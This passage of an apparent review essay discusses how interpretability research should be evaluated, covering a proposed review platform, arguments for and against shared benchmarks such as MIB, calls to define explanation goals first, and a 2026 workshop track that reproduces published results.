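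Lan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers with deadlines gain little prestige from checking small parts of other people's papers. The platform would therefore give each user a public record of reviews and contributions, much as programmers build a reputation on GitHub or Stack Overflow. This could work if employers and universities cared about such a record, but for now they mostly look at papers. MIAME, a set of minimum reporting rules for microarray experiments in biology, is a more encouraging precedent, although following reporting rules takes much less effort than sustaining a platform that needs constant volunteers.

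Lan and colleagues also argue that practical success doesn't make formal standards unnecessary. Even when a method is said to steer a model well, someone still has to define "well" and check that the test resembled the conditions of actual use. AuditBench's results support this argument, since its ranking of tools depended on how its team had planted the faults.

### Would a common benchmark help?

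Supporters of a common benchmark point to ImageNet, where public scores quickly exposed weak ideas, and say that interpretability researchers lack any comparable check. If both points hold, even an imperfect score should be better than none.

The lesson from ImageNet holds only where people trust the score. LATEC and Meta-Rank ranked attribution methods on a large scale, but their rankings conflicted, and there is little sign that researchers dropped any method because of them. Researchers can expose weak ideas without an agreed score. Within about two years of Anthropic's 2023 results, they had used random controls and practical tasks to find serious problems with SAEs. But each critic had to design and defend a new test, which is slow, and new SAE designs kept appearing in the meantime.

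Opponents worry that settling on a score too early will pull research towards whatever it measures. MIB's circuit tasks, for example, all end in a short answer, so researchers who want a good score have little reason to study longer texts. But the lack of a benchmark did not keep research broad, since the sentence about Mary and John was already the field's favourite example before MIB existed. A benchmark can even widen the range of tests. MIB added models on which a method that excelled on GPT-2 did badly.

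They also expect researchers to game any score, and MAttr's inflated result on MIB supports this. But the same episode shows an advantage of a shared test. Because MAttr's circuits were public and the tasks were fixed, a rival team could expose the overshoot within a month. Outsiders may need years to find a similar flaw when inventors choose their own tests.

Another objection is that interpretability has several goals, and no single score can measure them all. As with attribution, this rules out one ranking for the whole field, but methods that share a goal, such as two SAE designs, can still be compared. The field therefore needs several benchmarks, each with a stated purpose.

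Results from models with a known answer may not carry over to the models people want to understand. Good scores therefore can't replace other checks, although in image classification they largely could. In their survey, Barez and colleagues respond with a unified framework that evaluates claims along five dimensions instead of one.

### Definitions before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the argument about benchmarks starts too late, because researchers have developed methods before deciding what an explanation is for. For example, an SAE's user must choose how sparse it should be, but nobody has formally specified what that choice means for the explanation. They want researchers to define the problem first, then the properties a good explanation needs, and then how to test and use it. They reject a universal benchmark and instead want researchers to show that each automatic score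 predicts how well people do on a particular task, such as finding a bug.

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three opposing views, including the argument that deep learning also succeeded before it had a theory. Another is that existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on, so researchers should throw them out and keep exploring. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by "foundations" they mean clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about current ones. This is a good answer, since researchers also need a goal and a test to know which methods to throw out.

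The remaining objection is that quick, informal work can help practitioners now, while foundations may take years. They answer that principles will bring larger gains in the long run. That is plausible but unproven, and three-quarters of the people in their own survey said explanations had already helped them.

Their favourite example, counterfactual explanations, also weakens the case. They praise these explanations for having a precise goal, which is to find the smallest feasible change that would alter a decision. Yet Keane and colleagues found that most inventors of such methods reported no comparative test. A clear definition makes comparison possible, but researchers also need a reason to do it. The five-point checklist that Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend covers definitions, falsifiable claims, faithfulness, applications and evaluation in context, but it has no heading for whether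 a new method outperforms an old one.

Elsewhere, the paper addresses incentives by asking reviewers to treat a well-posed problem or a good evaluation as a contribution in its own right. It also exempts research whose main goal is scientific understanding of a model's internals. Many mechanistic interpretability researchers could claim that exemption, but they too need some way to tell whether an appealing account is correct.

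### Which proposals have taken effect?

Venues have made the most progress in encouraging random controls. For its October 2026 meeting, BlackboxNLP (2026) opened a special track for papers of up to six pages that reproduce established interpretability results. The organizers ask for random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on new datasets and models, and they acknowledge that such incremental work is usually hard to publish. In an accompanying challenge, which cites *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, participants take a published paper and tune its baselines properly, remove parts of the method to see which matter, or apply other metrics. Negative results are explicitly welcome.

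These checks exposed unfair comparisons in metric learning, and researchers can now get credit for running them on interpretability papers. But the track is voluntary, belongs to one workshop, and does not require the inventor of a new method to include a random control in the original paper. The NeurIPS 2025 workshop's rules on limitations and reproducibility do apply to inventors, but only to those who submit there, and the rules predate both *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and the audit proposal.

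The other ideas remain proposals. Lan and colleagues' paper appeared at the ACL's main conference in July 2026, but they acknowledge that their platform has yet to attract users. Authors can ignore the checklist, the three standards and the five-dimension framework without penalty. Reviewers could change that without waiting for a perfect benchmark, by asking authors to compare every new method with a random control and a properly tuned competing method.
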